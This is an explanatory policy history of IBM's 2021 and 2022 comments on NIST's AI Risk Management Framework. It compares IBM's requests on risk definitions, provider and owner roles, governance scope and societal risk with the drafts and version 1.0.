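# IBM's comments on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–2022

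## NIST's consultation and IBM's earlier policy on AI regulation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement, technical standards and testing. It also writes guides that help organizations manage particular kinds of risk, such as the Cybersecurity Framework and the Privacy Framework. Between July 2021 and January 2023, NIST wrote one for artificial intelligence, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), and asked for public comments along the way. IBM, which sells AI tools that other companies build into their own systems, sent comments at least twice. In both filings it cited its previously published position on how governments should regulate AI, which it called "precision regulation".

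### What Congress asked for

Congress called for the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization act. The act's section on NIST, codified in the U.S. Code as *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), gives the NIST director two years to "work to develop" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems, in collaboration with public and private organizations, and requires the director to update it periodically. NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, about three weeks after the two years ended.

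Congress also required the framework to offer standards, guidelines and best practices for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing whether a system is trustworthy, and reducing risks. It must set common definitions for properties such as explainability, fairness, safety and robustness, and provide case studies of the framework in use. It must align with international standards "as appropriate" and incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices. It may not require anyone to use a specific technology product or service. The section places these duties on NIST and none on companies.

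IBM later urged NIST to settle on shared definitions and to build on international standards, but the statute already required both. Their presence in the final framework is therefore weak evidence that IBM influenced NIST.

### What a risk management framework does

NIST opened the consultation with a notice in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, on 29 July 2021. The notice defined "managing" AI risks as identifying, assessing, responding to and communicating them. It listed five possible responses to a risk: avoid, mitigate, share, transfer or accept it. If an employer finds that its software for screening job applicants rejects older people more often than it should, the employer could stop using the software, have it corrected, divide responsibility with the vendor by contract, buy insurance, or knowingly carry on despite the problem. A risk management framework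 gives the employer a method for finding the problem, judging how serious it is and deciding who must act, but it leaves the choice of response to the employer.

NIST wanted the AI RMF to be a catalog of outcomes and approaches from which organizations could choose, and ruled out a single set of requirements for everyone. Two companies can therefore both follow the framework and end up with different safeguards. The framework is also voluntary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would require federal agencies to use it.

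### The rounds of consultation

NIST went through four rounds of comment before it published version 1.0.

| Date | What NIST published | Comments from IBM |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information (RFI) | Filing of 7 September 2021 |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper | No filing found |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft | Filing of 22 April 2022 |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft | IBM absent from NIST's list of commenters |
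| 26 January 2023 | AI RMF 1.0 | Not a comment round |

In the RFI, NIST proposed eight attributes for the framework, such as using plain language and fitting into an organization's existing risk management, and asked the public 12 questions. These ranged from the greatest challenges in managing AI risk to whether the framework should deal with governance at all. The RFI contained no draft text. NIST discussed the answers at a workshop in October 2021 and then wrote a short outline, the *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), with comments due by 25 January 2022. It later released two full drafts and held a workshop on each.

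It was the concept paper that introduced the four core functions, the groups of activities around which NIST built the framework:

- Map: the organization establishes the context in which an AI system will work and lists the risks that arise there.
- Measure: it analyzes, quantifies or tracks those risks where it can.
- Manage: it ranks the risks and decides which to avoid, reduce, share, transfer or accept.
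- Govern: it puts in place the policies, procedures and assigned roles that the other three functions depend on.

NIST wrote that the information an organization gathers during mapping may show that an AI system is unwarranted, and that the organization should stop developing it or not deploy it. The concept paper listed governing last to stress that it continues throughout the system's life, while NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists it first. Each function is divided into categories, and these into subcategories that describe specific outcomes. NIST also planned for profiles, which are versions of the framework adapted to one sector, technology or use.

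When IBM made its first filing in September 2021, no public text yet included the framework's four functions. IBM was commenting on a plan and a list of questions, which limits what the filing can show about its views. IBM did not comment on the framework's actual wording until its April 2022 filing.

### Which rounds IBM answered

The first filing, IBM (2021), is dated 7 September, within the deadline, which NIST (2021) had extended from 19 August to 15 September. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Francesca Rossi, its global leader for AI ethics, signed it. They co-chaired the company's internal AI Ethics Board. Chris Padilla, vice president of government and regulatory affairs, signed the second filing, IBM (2022). NIST also lists IBM among the commenters in *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022).

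No IBM filing on the concept paper has been found, but IBM may have sent one. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency's page on the history of the framework, records the call for comments on the concept paper but mentions no posted replies, although other organizations certainly sent some. IBM's April 2022 filing does not refer to an earlier comment on the concept paper, but it does not refer to the September filing either, so the omission does not show whether IBM commented on the concept paper.

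The evidence is better for the second draft. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists Google, Microsoft, Intel and Amazon Web Services among the commenters, but not IBM. IBM most likely filed nothing in that round, though it could have made its views known in other ways, such as at the workshop in October 2022.

Two trade groups with large technology firms among their members commented more often. BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents makers of business software, commented on the concept paper and the second draft. IBM was a member at the time, listed among 30 companies in a footnote to BSA's concept paper comments (BSA, 2022). The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which describes its members as companies "from all corners of the technology sector", wrote in its second-draft comments that it had also responded to all three earlier rounds.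 IBM's membership in ITI is unconfirmed.

The views of these groups, even BSA's, cannot fill the gaps in IBM's record, because an association's letter states a position that 30 companies could accept, not necessarily what any one of them would have written alone. In January 2022 BSA told NIST that the four functions were a solid foundation. Three months later IBM, a BSA member, suggested organizing the framework by design, development and deployment instead. The two were hardly opponents, since IBM took that alternative from BSA's own guide to bias in AI.

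### Precision regulation, January 2020

On 21 January 2020, more than a year and a half before IBM's first filing, Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, which set out what IBM wanted from governments. They directed the IBM Policy Lab, which the company had set up to develop policy proposals. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, was due to host a panel on AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos the next day. According to *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020), IBM wanted rules somewhat stricter than industry would write for itself but looser than governments might impose on their own. Padilla, who would sign the April 2022 filing, told Brody and Carville that if companies simply refused or waited, governments would be more likely to react to some incident with "prescriptive, top-down regulation".

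The full text survives in a later PDF copy, in which IBM changed at least one passage. Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*, wrote that IBM had supported the AI principles of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization; the later copy has "the EU and the OECD AI Principles". The substance seems to be original, since the extracts from 2020 contain all five of the paper's demands on companies. A news report from the launch, VentureBeat's *IBM unveils Policy Lab advocates precision regulation of AI*, also describes the split between providers and owners, the risk assessment and the role for NIST. The ideas can therefore be dated to January 2020 with more confidence than the exact wording of every passage.

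In the paper, IBM argued that no single set of rules can suit every industry that uses AI, so it based its proposal on three pillars. The first is accountability in proportion to the risk of the application and the role of the company. The second is transparency about where and how a system is used and why it reaches its results. The third is fairness and security, which companies are to check by testing for bias before deployment and, as appropriate, afterwards.

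The paper classes a company as a "provider", an "owner" or both, according to the stage at which it is involved. Early on, organizations contribute research, tools and programming interfaces; later, organizations train, manage, operate or own the models that go into commercial use. IBM argues that responsibility at each stage should go to whoever has better control over preventing harm. The principle is sensible, and it also suits IBM's business, since many of its products are general-purpose tools that clients train with their own data. The 2020 wording seems to make training the owner's role, and in such cases the owner would be the client. IBM's September 2021 filing changed, or at least blurred, this distinction by describing providers as those who "design and develop" AI systems and owners as those who adopt and deploy them.

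Every provider and owner would carry out an initial risk assessment to determine how strict the rules should be. They would consider the potential harm from the intended use, how autonomous the system is, and whether the user relies on it substantially. A program that rejects loan applications without human review would score high on all three, while one that suggests a tag for a holiday photograph would score low. Higher-risk AI applications would then need a second, more detailed assessment.

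The paper gives no thresholds and leaves the first risk rating to the company. It calls for detailed, auditable records of the assessment only for high-risk uses, while for some low-risk uses "a more cursory appraisal would likely suffice". A company that wrongly rates its system as low-risk would therefore leave the least evidence of how it reached that rating. The paper does not discuss this weakness, which matters because the scheme depends heavily on the first rating.

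The five demands on companies all vary with that rating:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, or someone similar, who answers for internal guidance and compliance. An ethics board could be part of this.
2. Assess risk before anything else, and keep the records of high-risk assessments for a minimum period.
3. Disclose the purpose of an AI system to consumers and businesses. Companies would not have to reveal source code or trade secrets, and harmless applications might need less disclosure or none.
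4. Make systems explainable where their decisions or recommendations could significantly affect individuals. This includes keeping audit trails for input and training data, and giving users information such as confidence measures and error analysis.
5. Test for bias, fairness, robustness and security both before and after release, and fix what the tests find. Owners would also have to make sure that their use of a system complies with existing law, including the law against discrimination.

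Not every proposal in the paper calls for a new law. On testing, it argues that governments can get good results without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements" if companies follow agreed definitions, best practices and global standards. It recommends that governments designate or recognize existing "co-regulatory mechanisms", such as NIST in the United States and the standards body CENELEC in Europe, to bring interested parties together to create definitions, benchmarks, frameworks and standards for AI. It also recommends that governments help pay for shared AI testing facilities and reward companies that adopt recognized standards, possibly with some protection from liability.

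Soon after the launch, Hagemann told the trade publication TechTarget that the Policy Lab was gathering industry support for formal standards through NIST and other standards bodies (*IBM's Policy Lab calls for AI regulation*). Eleven months after the paper appeared, Congress gave NIST a job much like the one IBM had described. IBM had asked for NIST to lead a consultation before the 2021 one began, but nothing in the public record shows that its proposal was the reason for Congress's decision. NIST was already working in the area and had issued a plan for federal involvement in AI standards in August 2019.

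## What IBM asked for in September 2021

Montgomery and Rossi signed the nine-page filing, which answers all 12 of NIST's questions in order. Much of it describes IBM's own practice or agrees with NIST. For example, IBM called the eight attributes NIST had proposed for the framework appropriate and sufficient. IBM also made requests specific enough to trace in the later texts. It wanted NIST to work in a certain order, adopt certain definitions, draw on certain tools and standards, and keep the meaning of "governance" narrow.

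### Assessing risk before technical questions

IBM advised NIST to settle practical questions first, above all how companies should assess risk at successive stages of an AI system's development. Technical questions such as explainability and transparency could come later. Risk changes between stages. For example, software that ranks job applicants may look harmless while a vendor is training it but become dangerous once an employer lets it reject people automatically.

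NIST worked in that order. Three months later, in the concept paper, NIST defined risk and laid out the four functions but did not define explainability, fairness or robustness. In version 1.0, NIST opens with a chapter on risk and then turns to the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which organizations are to evaluate under the measure function.

NIST had a pattern organized around activities before it read any replies to the RFI. In the tenth question, it pointed to its Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks, which it had built from functions, categories and subcategories. The concept paper proposed a similar structure, and IBM's advice probably does not explain that choice.

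IBM also did not get the "coherent methodological approach" it wanted. In version 1.0, NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It leaves each organization to decide how much risk to bear, and concedes that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure risk or trustworthiness. The Playbook, an online companion in which NIST suggests actions for each subcategory, offers more method. Its *Govern* chapter describes a typical approach, which is to multiply impact by likelihood and place the result on a scale, such as red, amber and green. This is crude because very different risks can get the same score. If a company scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, a catastrophic but unlikely fault (5 × 2) gets the same 10 as a trivial one that is almost certain (2 × 5).

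### Why responsibility is spread across many parties

NIST's first question was about the greatest challenges in managing AI risk. IBM answered that the work is "highly distributed", for four reasons:

1. Companies play different roles from one engagement or business model to the next.
2. Business models in the technology sector change quickly.
3. AI models, the ways of developing them and their applications also change over time.
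4. AI is versatile, so many of the most significant risks depend on the use.

Either the customer or the developer may decide what a system is for. An integrator may combine tools from several vendors. If a system is sensitive to new training data, a later user may be the right party to test it for bias, and some risks appear so far downstream that the developer can do little early on to reduce them. These points are plausible, and they again suit IBM's business.

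Version 1.0 of NIST's framework includes three of IBM's four reasons. It acknowledges that developers often lack information about how others may use their system, and that a deployer may not realize that its particular use carries risks the developer never considered. It also mentions changing data and the importance of context, but the challenges it describes do not include the rapid change in business models.

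IBM and NIST drew different conclusions from it, however. Later in the filing, IBM repeated recommendations it had published in May 2021, including that any requirement to assess impacts before deployment should focus on the owners of the high-risk systems with the greatest potential for harm. If a lender trained a general-purpose IBM tool on its own loan records, IBM would expect the lender to do the assessment. NIST wrote that all the AI actors involved share responsibility for a trustworthy system, and that each should manage risk in what it develops, deploys or uses. By that standard, IBM should also manage the risks in its tool. NIST's position makes it harder for either company to deny responsibility, but it doesn't assign a definite task to either.

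IBM and NIST were closer on the people who act on a system's output. IBM described AI as a supplement to human judgment and argued that whoever is accountable for a decision must understand the system's capabilities and limitations. In version 1.0, NIST asks organizations to document a system's knowledge limits and define how proficient its operators must be. NIST also cautions, which IBM's answer does not, that in some tasks, such as judgments based on perception, AI can amplify human bias and make the joint decision worse than one made by the person or the AI alone. NIST wants more research on whether people have the power and the incentive to challenge a system's recommendations.

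### Explainability, fairness and robustness

IBM wanted everyone in the consultation to use the same language and offered definitions of four terms. It defined transparency as a system's ability to share information about its design and development. The other three definitions compare with version 1.0 of the framework as follows.

| Term | IBM, September 2021 | NIST, AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | A system's ability to explain its predictions in terms people can interpret, and to give insight into the causes of its decisions | A representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates; interpretability is a separate term, for the meaning of its output in light of its purpose |
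| Fairness | Equitable treatment of individuals or groups, with equity depending on context | Concern for equality and equity, addressed through issues such as harmful bias and discrimination; standards vary by culture and application |
| Robustness | Ability to handle exceptional conditions, such as abnormal inputs, and to respond well to deliberate attacks | Ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances |

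The most substantial difference is over explainability. NIST distinguishes "how" a system reached a decision, which is explainability, from "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user, which is interpretability. For a refused loan, explainability would mean describing how the model weighs income, debts and payment history, while interpretability would mean telling the applicant that her debts are too high for her income. IBM's single definition covers both, and its phrase about the causes of decisions is arguably closer to what NIST calls interpretability. A company could satisfy IBM's definition by giving the applicant a good explanation, without ever describing the model's workings to an auditor.

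The RFI had already listed "explainability and interpretability" together, and IBM defined only explainability. NIST also published its own research on the psychology of the two concepts in 2021, and version 1.0 refers to that research. NIST did not arrive at the distinction between them by rejecting IBM's text.

NIST took its definition of robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international technical specification published after IBM's filing. NIST added that a system in an unexpected setting should also minimize potential harm to people. It deals with attacks mainly under another heading, "secure and resilient", which also covers the poisoning of training data and the theft of models. For a machine that reads bank checks, coping with faded ink is a matter of robustness, while resisting a forger who alters a few marks to make it read a larger sum is a matter of security. The separation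 is incomplete, since NIST says that resilience relates to robustness and extends to adversarial use. Still, organizations evaluate validity and security under different subcategories, whereas IBM's definition would have put both kinds of failure together.

IBM also suggested making robustness a fourth principle. The RFI reserved the word "principles" for transparency, fairness and accountability, and treated robustness as one characteristic among many. IBM argued that a system that is easily attacked, or that cannot reproduce its results, puts the other three principles at risk. NIST dropped the separate tier and listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Robustness is not one of the seven, but NIST came close to IBM's position by including it in "valid and reliable", which it calls a necessary condition of trustworthiness and treats as the base for the others.

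IBM's and NIST's definitions of fairness hardly conflict, though NIST's discussion is broader. IBM gives the example of a lack of diversity in training data that leads to biased output. NIST would class that as computational and statistical bias, and it names two more kinds: systemic bias, which can come from an organization's practices or from society at large, and human-cognitive bias, which affects how people interpret a system's output. NIST also warns that removing harmful bias does not make a system fair, because people with disabilities may be unable to use a system even if its predictions are balanced across demographic groups.

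### AI FactSheets

When NIST asked for useful tools and methods, IBM recommended three of its own toolkits: AI FactSheets 360, AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360. It also attached a paper by its researchers on the first. IBM stood to gain if a federal framework adopted its format, though this does not make the advice bad.

A FactSheet is a record of how an organization built and deployed an AI model or service. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) gives a template with ten questions. Some cover the model's purpose and intended domain, its training and test data, its design, its inputs and outputs, and its performance, including bias and robustness. The others cover when the model works well or poorly and whether users can get an explanation of its decisions.

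The example FactSheet describes a model that finds objects in photographs. The model recognizes 80 classes of object, such as people, bicycles and cars, and its developers trained it on COCO, a collection of labeled images released in 2015. The user supplies an image and a probability threshold, which is 0.7 by default. The model returns each object that meets the threshold, with a label and the coordinates of a box around it. A programmer can use the FactSheet to decide whether the model suits a planned product.

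An ethics board would need other information. Richards and colleagues imagine a city that uses the same model to sort residents' photos of graffiti, broken glass and open hydrants, and to send out repair crews. If crowded streets make damage harder to detect, wealthier and less crowded neighborhoods may get more repairs. A list of object classes wouldn't reveal this, so the board's FactSheet covers data handling, privacy law and every possible issue of bias.

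For this reason, the paper rejects a single template and sets out a seven-step method instead. A team first asks the people who will read a FactSheet what they need to know, then asks the people who build the model what they can record. It drafts a template, fills it in as a trial, has the actual developers complete it, tests the result on readers and adapts it for other audiences. IBM told NIST that this process could help any organization decide what to measure to assess risk. The evidence is IBM's own experience with nearly two dozen models. The paper does not compare FactSheets with other forms of documentation or show that they prevented harm.

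NIST did not name FactSheets in version 1.0. It encouraged developers to try different transparency tools together with deployers, and Congress had barred it from requiring a specific product. In the Playbook, NIST cites two IBM papers on FactSheets among eleven references on transparent risk management policies. *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, one of the two, covers the same subject as the attached paper. But in *Measure*, NIST gives datasheets for datasets and model cards, two formats from outside IBM, as examples of good documentation. NIST has added sources to the Playbook since 2023, so the current list does not show when it added the IBM papers.

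Richards and colleagues expected documentation standards like those for nutrition labels to emerge eventually. NIST has since chosen documentation of AI datasets and models as one of two topics for a pilot in which it drafts texts for standards bodies to develop.

### SR 11-7 and the ISO management standard

IBM also recommended texts from outside the company, including SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's April 2011 guidance to banks on model risk. The guidance covers quantitative methods that turn input data into estimates, such as a model that predicts how many borrowers will default. IBM praised it as effective "soft law", meaning informal guidance and standards, because it focuses on outcomes and does not depend on a particular technology. IBM asked NIST to prioritize finding and categorizing such texts during the rest of the consultation.

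The comparison with banking has a weakness that IBM did not mention. Supervisors examine banks and can press them to correct poor practice, so banks have reason to follow guidance even when it is not binding. NIST has no such power over companies that use AI. If SR 11-7 worked well, supervision may be part of the reason.

NIST does not name SR 11-7 in version 1.0, though it tells organizations to follow existing guidelines for their sector. It does cite the guidance in the Playbook, on risk tolerance, documentation, roles and the responsibility of executives. The Playbook also recommends "effective challenge", a banking practice in which experts with enough authority to change a decision question it. In the Playbook's *Manage* section, NIST cites SR 11-7 under all four subcategories on ranking and responding to risks. Of IBM's recommendations, this one is the most visible in NIST's documents,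 but that is weak evidence that IBM influenced NIST. NIST cites SR 11-7 alongside a US bank regulator's handbook and a Canadian guideline on the same subject, which suggests that it drew on banking practice generally.

IBM called it "imperative" that NIST take account of existing standards work. It pointed to a coming ISO standard on AI management systems, which would describe when and how an organization should consider assessing AI risks or impacts. IBM gave January 2022 as the target date, but the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, eleven months after version 1.0 of NIST's framework.

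NIST therefore could not build on the finished text, but it used other ISO documents throughout. In version 1.0, NIST adapts its account of risk from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and takes its definition of residual risk from an ISO vocabulary guide. In the Playbook's entries for the first five Govern categories, NIST lists ISO documents on data management, AI applications and human-centered design, but not the new standard, ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's resource center does offer a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of the AI RMF to parts of that standard.

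### What "governance" should cover

IBM's filing differs most clearly from the final framework on governance. NIST had asked whether the framework should address governance, and gave as examples the makeup of design teams, monitoring and evaluation, and grievance and redress. IBM said it should, provided that this meant best practices and recommendations and excluded formal regulatory enforcement. It warned that without good governance, even a robust framework could suffer from "undetected programmatic weaknesses".

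IBM then asked NIST to narrow the term "governance" to describe how the measures an organization takes to create fairness, transparency and accountability "are tested, monitored, and defended". This definition covers monitoring and evaluation but does not mention who sits on a design team or how an injured person can complain.

NIST went the other way. In the concept paper, NIST made governance both a function of its own and a part of every other function. In version 1.0, NIST gave the govern function six categories and 19 subcategories:

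1. Policies and procedures for mapping, measuring and managing risk are in place, transparent and effective.
2. The right teams and individuals have the authority, responsibility and training to manage risk.
3. The organization gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in its risk management.
4. Teams are committed to a culture that considers and communicates risk.
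5. The organization has processes for engaging with relevant AI actors, including people outside the team that built or deployed the system.
6. Policies address risks and benefits from third-party software, data and the rest of the supply chain.

If a bank scores loan applicants with a vendor's model, governance in IBM's sense means regularly testing the model for bias and being able to defend the results. NIST places most of that testing under the measure function. The govern function also covers which executives are accountable for the model's risks, whether the bank keeps an inventory of its AI systems, how it will retire the model safely, and what it will do if the vendor's data fails.

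IBM's narrow definition of governance seems inconsistent with the rest of its filing. In it, IBM describes its AI Ethics Board as a "centralized governance mechanism" that reviews policies, research, products and communications. In 2020, IBM had also wanted companies to appoint a lead official for AI ethics. Both are governance in NIST's broad sense. IBM may have wanted only to keep the discussion manageable, since the only reason it gave for the narrower definition was to "scope this conversation in future consultations". NIST had settled on a broader definition by December 2021.

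NIST may change the third category. IBM had told the agency that a more diverse, knowledgeable and skilled workforce can help reduce risk. But according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and a revised version is in progress.

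## What IBM asked NIST to change in April 2022

In its six-page filing of April 2022, IBM answered questions that NIST (2022) had asked readers of the initial draft. IBM called the draft "very much on the right trajectory" and made three main recommendations. It asked NIST to include the size of a harm in the definition of risk, to call those who develop AI systems "providers" and those who deploy them "owners", and to separate risks that an organization can address from those that affect society as a whole. IBM also made smaller requests in its detailed answers, including a simpler structure and more openness toward users.

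### The size of a harm

In the initial draft, NIST treated risk as a function of an event's likelihood and "the adverse impacts that could arise" from it. IBM proposed adding "magnitude" or "degree of" before "adverse impacts", since risk depends on how badly an event would affect someone as well as how likely it is.

Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The expected losses, probability times amount, are $100 and $10,000. If the company looked only at likelihood, it would deal with the $1,000 risk first, although the expected loss from the $1 million risk is 100 times as large. Even expected loss can understate severity. A firm with $200,000 in the bank could survive a guaranteed loss of $10,000, but a loss of $1 million would bankrupt it.

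NIST's wording for what it combines with likelihood changed from text to text:

| Text | NIST's wording |
|---|---|
| Concept paper, December 2021 | "the consequences of the corresponding events" |
| Initial draft, March 2022 | "the adverse impacts that could arise" |
| Second draft, August 2022 | "the magnitude (or degree) of the consequences" |
| Version 1.0, January 2023 | "the magnitude or degree of the consequences" |

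Both of IBM's words first appeared in the second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), about four months after the filing. The timing and the pairing of "magnitude" with "degree" make it plausible that IBM's comment prompted the change.

The word "magnitude" may have come from a source other than IBM. NIST credits no commenter. It cites ISO 31000 for its account of consequences, and it cites Circular A-130, a White House budget office policy on federal information, for a sentence that contains the phrase "magnitude of harm". Other commenters also criticized the definition. MITRE (2022), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, asked NIST to clarify it, and Dadfarnia argued that risk also depends on how much is known about the event. Someone besides IBM may well have asked for "magnitude" too.

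NIST made a similar change in the framework's core, where it matters more in practice. A subcategory in the initial draft called for organizations to understand the "likelihood of each harm". NIST changed this to the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact" in the second draft and kept the phrase in version 1.0. The initial draft already told organizations to rank risks by impact as well as likelihood, so IBM's edit brought the definition into line with that guidance.

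NIST did not keep the rest of the definition. IBM had agreed with the initial draft that risk measures how far an event affects someone negatively, but from the second draft on, NIST returned to the broader view of its concept paper, in which consequences "can be positive, negative, or both". The initial draft had mixed the two ideas, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Response to NIST on Draft Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework* called the draft's meanings of risk "contradictory". Version 1.0 gives the broad definition first and then a narrower formula for negative impacts. For a lender, risk in the broad sense covers both the chance that a model wrongly refuses loans and the chance that it finds good borrowers whom the old rules missed.

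### Providers, owners and AI actors

The initial draft sorted the framework's audience into groups. "AI system stakeholders" were those with the most control over designing, developing, deploying and acquiring AI systems. "Operators and evaluators" included private-sector researchers, system operators and expert end users. IBM objected that the definition of stakeholders covered almost the entire life of a system, and that the groups overlapped. A researcher at a private company who controls a model's design, for example, would belong to both groups.

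IBM proposed the terms "provider" and "owner" from its 2020 policy paper, and pointed out that NIST already used "owner" when discussing risk thresholds. IBM wanted the labels to show what each party should be responsible for.

NIST dropped the stakeholder groups in the second draft but did not adopt IBM's labels. It took over the OECD's term "AI actors" and described in an appendix what these actors do. In version 1.0 the main tasks follow the life of a system:

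- Design: setting out the system's purpose and requirements, and gathering and cleaning data.
- Development: building, training and testing models.
- Deployment: piloting the system, checking that it works with older systems, and making sure that it complies with regulations.
- Operation and monitoring: running the system and regularly assessing its output and effects.

Other tasks, such as procurement, impact assessment and oversight, have their own entries. Between the second draft and version 1.0, NIST went further in naming tasks instead of people, changing "procurers" to "procurement tasks" and "AI impact assessors" to "AI impact assessment tasks".

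NIST's categories are closer to what IBM requested in 2021 than to what it requested in 2022. In its 2021 filing, IBM warned NIST against "artificial categories" such as "users" and asked for "real-world functions", such as providing training data or defining what a system is for. NIST's description of design covers both examples, but NIST also has an entry for "end users", which is nearly the category IBM had complained about.

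IBM seems aware of its labels' limits. In the paragraph that proposes them, it concedes that the parties "do not always fit neatly" into categories, and that responsibility should depend on what each one does, such as curating training data or configuring a system. If a hospital buys a model for reading X-rays and retrains it on its own images, the vendor is a provider, but the hospital is arguably both an owner and a provider. The labels then don't show who should check the training images. NIST's list handles this case better because whoever trains the model is performing a development task.

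As two defined roles, the labels would at least give the hospital and the vendor a starting point for a contract on who is responsible if the model misses a tumor. A long list of tasks does not settle that. Version 1.0 contains the phrases "AI system owners" and "system provider", but NIST defines neither, and the reference to owners predates IBM's filing.

IBM also asked NIST to acknowledge that managing AI risk is a shared responsibility in which different parties handle different aspects. In the second draft, NIST acknowledged only that the responsibility is shared, writing that people should consider the "shared responsibility of all AI actors" when deciding whom to hold accountable. In version 1.0, NIST changed this to "the role of AI actors", which is closer to IBM's view. IBM appears to have sent no comments on the second draft, so someone else probably had more influence on this last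 change.

### Lifecycle stages or functions

IBM praised the detail of the initial draft but asked NIST to simplify the core's layers of functions, categories and subcategories, and its division into map, measure and manage. IBM preferred to organize the work by design, development and deployment, as BSA had done in its June 2021 guide, *Confronting Bias*. IBM had also recommended the guide in its first filing, describing it as the product of several industries, with a method for assessing the impact of AI systems and reducing unintended bias.

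Sorting by stage groups tasks by when a team does them, while sorting by function groups them by kind. If a bank builds a model to score loan applicants, sorting by stage would put choosing the data under design, testing for bias under development, and watching for errors in use under deployment. NIST's scheme would put both the bias testing and the error monitoring under the measure function.

IBM argued that the stages fit better with how organizations divide responsibility. That is plausible, since the people who build a model often don't run it, and organizing by stage would let each team find its duties in one place. An advantage of NIST's arrangement is that it shows organizations must measure risks repeatedly, because a model that passed its tests before release can still go wrong when the applicants change. BSA's guide deals with bias, whereas NIST also had to cover safety, security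 and privacy.

It is unclear how much of NIST's core IBM wanted to replace. In one answer, IBM called the stages "more representative of existing approaches", which suggests it wanted them to replace NIST's functions. Two answers later, however, it asked NIST to consider BSA's approach only "as a supplement" to the core.

NIST kept all four functions and did not simplify the categories and subcategories under them. Between the second draft and version 1.0, the number of categories stayed at 19 and the number of subcategories rose from 60 to 72. Some of the additions are useful, such as procedures for retiring AI systems safely, but they give a small company more to read and choose from.

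The second draft also added a lifecycle diagram adapted from the OECD, with a chart of the people who work at each stage. NIST had already drawn its functions around a lifecycle of pre-design, design and development, testing, and deployment in the concept paper, so the new diagram may not have been a concession to IBM. IBM's three stages are most visible in the appendix on AI actors, where NIST uses them, along with operation and monitoring, to describe who does the work.

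IBM also asked NIST to include open-source efforts, such as the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data project, in the framework's scope because many of them produce technology for assessing and managing risk. NIST does not mention the project in either part of version 1.0. It did invite outsiders to contribute toolkits and datasets to its planned online resource center, and material from companies was eligible if it was free and publicly available.

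### Risks to society

IBM made a milder request about societal risks in its cover letter than in its detailed answer. In the letter, IBM asked NIST to "segment" risks into those close to an organization and those that are society-wide. In the answer, it asked NIST to make clear that broader societal risks "lie outside the scope of the AI RMF", though they remained an important part of the wider discussion about AI.

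IBM wanted a narrower scope because the initial draft gave organizations too broad a set of things to consider. It said a narrower scope would direct their attention to "clear, observable, and identifiable risks" from particular systems and assign each risk to the party best placed to deal with it. This argument has some merit. An employer can test whether its hiring software rejects older applicants too often, but it cannot easily measure how hiring software in general affects the labor market, or fix a problem there alone.

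Some harms to society come from many decisions that each look minor. If most employers in a city buy the same software, and it marks down applicants who took years off to raise children, one of those applicants may find no work at all, while each employer sees only the small risk from its own decisions. A framework with the limits IBM asked for would give none of these employers a reason to look further.

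The request also fits poorly with another part of IBM's filing, where IBM agreed with NIST's division of harms into harm to people, organizations and systems. NIST's examples of harm to systems were large-scale damage to the financial system or the global supply chain, which are societal risks in the ordinary sense of the term.

A week after IBM commented, Schuett and Anderljung (2022), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, asked NIST to put more emphasis on unlikely events with very large effects, especially "catastrophic risks to society". This was the opposite of IBM's request. Their *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* argued that such events deserve attention despite their low probability because so much is at stake. IBM's case for adding "magnitude" rests on the same logic. Schuett and Anderljung also noted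 that an older NIST guide to risk assessment already included catastrophic effects in its scale of impacts.

Schuett and Anderljung were concerned partly about foundation models, large pre-trained models that companies adapt for many products. A security flaw in one such model could spread to all the products built on it. They were unsure how large such systemic risks already were, or how much risk management could do about them, but they wanted NIST to name these risks as an example of harm.

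NIST had itself raised catastrophic risk in the concept paper, which discussed managing the combined risk from improbable but very harmful effects and the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". The initial draft omitted this passage, and Schuett and Anderljung asked NIST to put it back in the section on challenges for AI risk management.

NIST did not restore the passage, but in the second draft it added a stronger instruction to the same section. NIST wrote that an organization should safely stop building or using a system that is already causing severe harm, or one where "catastrophic risks are present". The location suggests that NIST was responding to Schuett and Anderljung, or to others who made the same point. NIST did not restore the reference to the alignment of advanced systems or adopt their proposal to make alignment with human values and intentions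 a guiding principle.

Under the second draft, work was to stop until the organization had sufficiently "mitigated" the risks. Version 1.0 keeps the instruction but changes "mitigated" to "managed", which could matter because managing a risk can mean transferring or accepting it. On a literal reading, a company could then resume work without making the system any safer, although that would hardly fit the passage's purpose.

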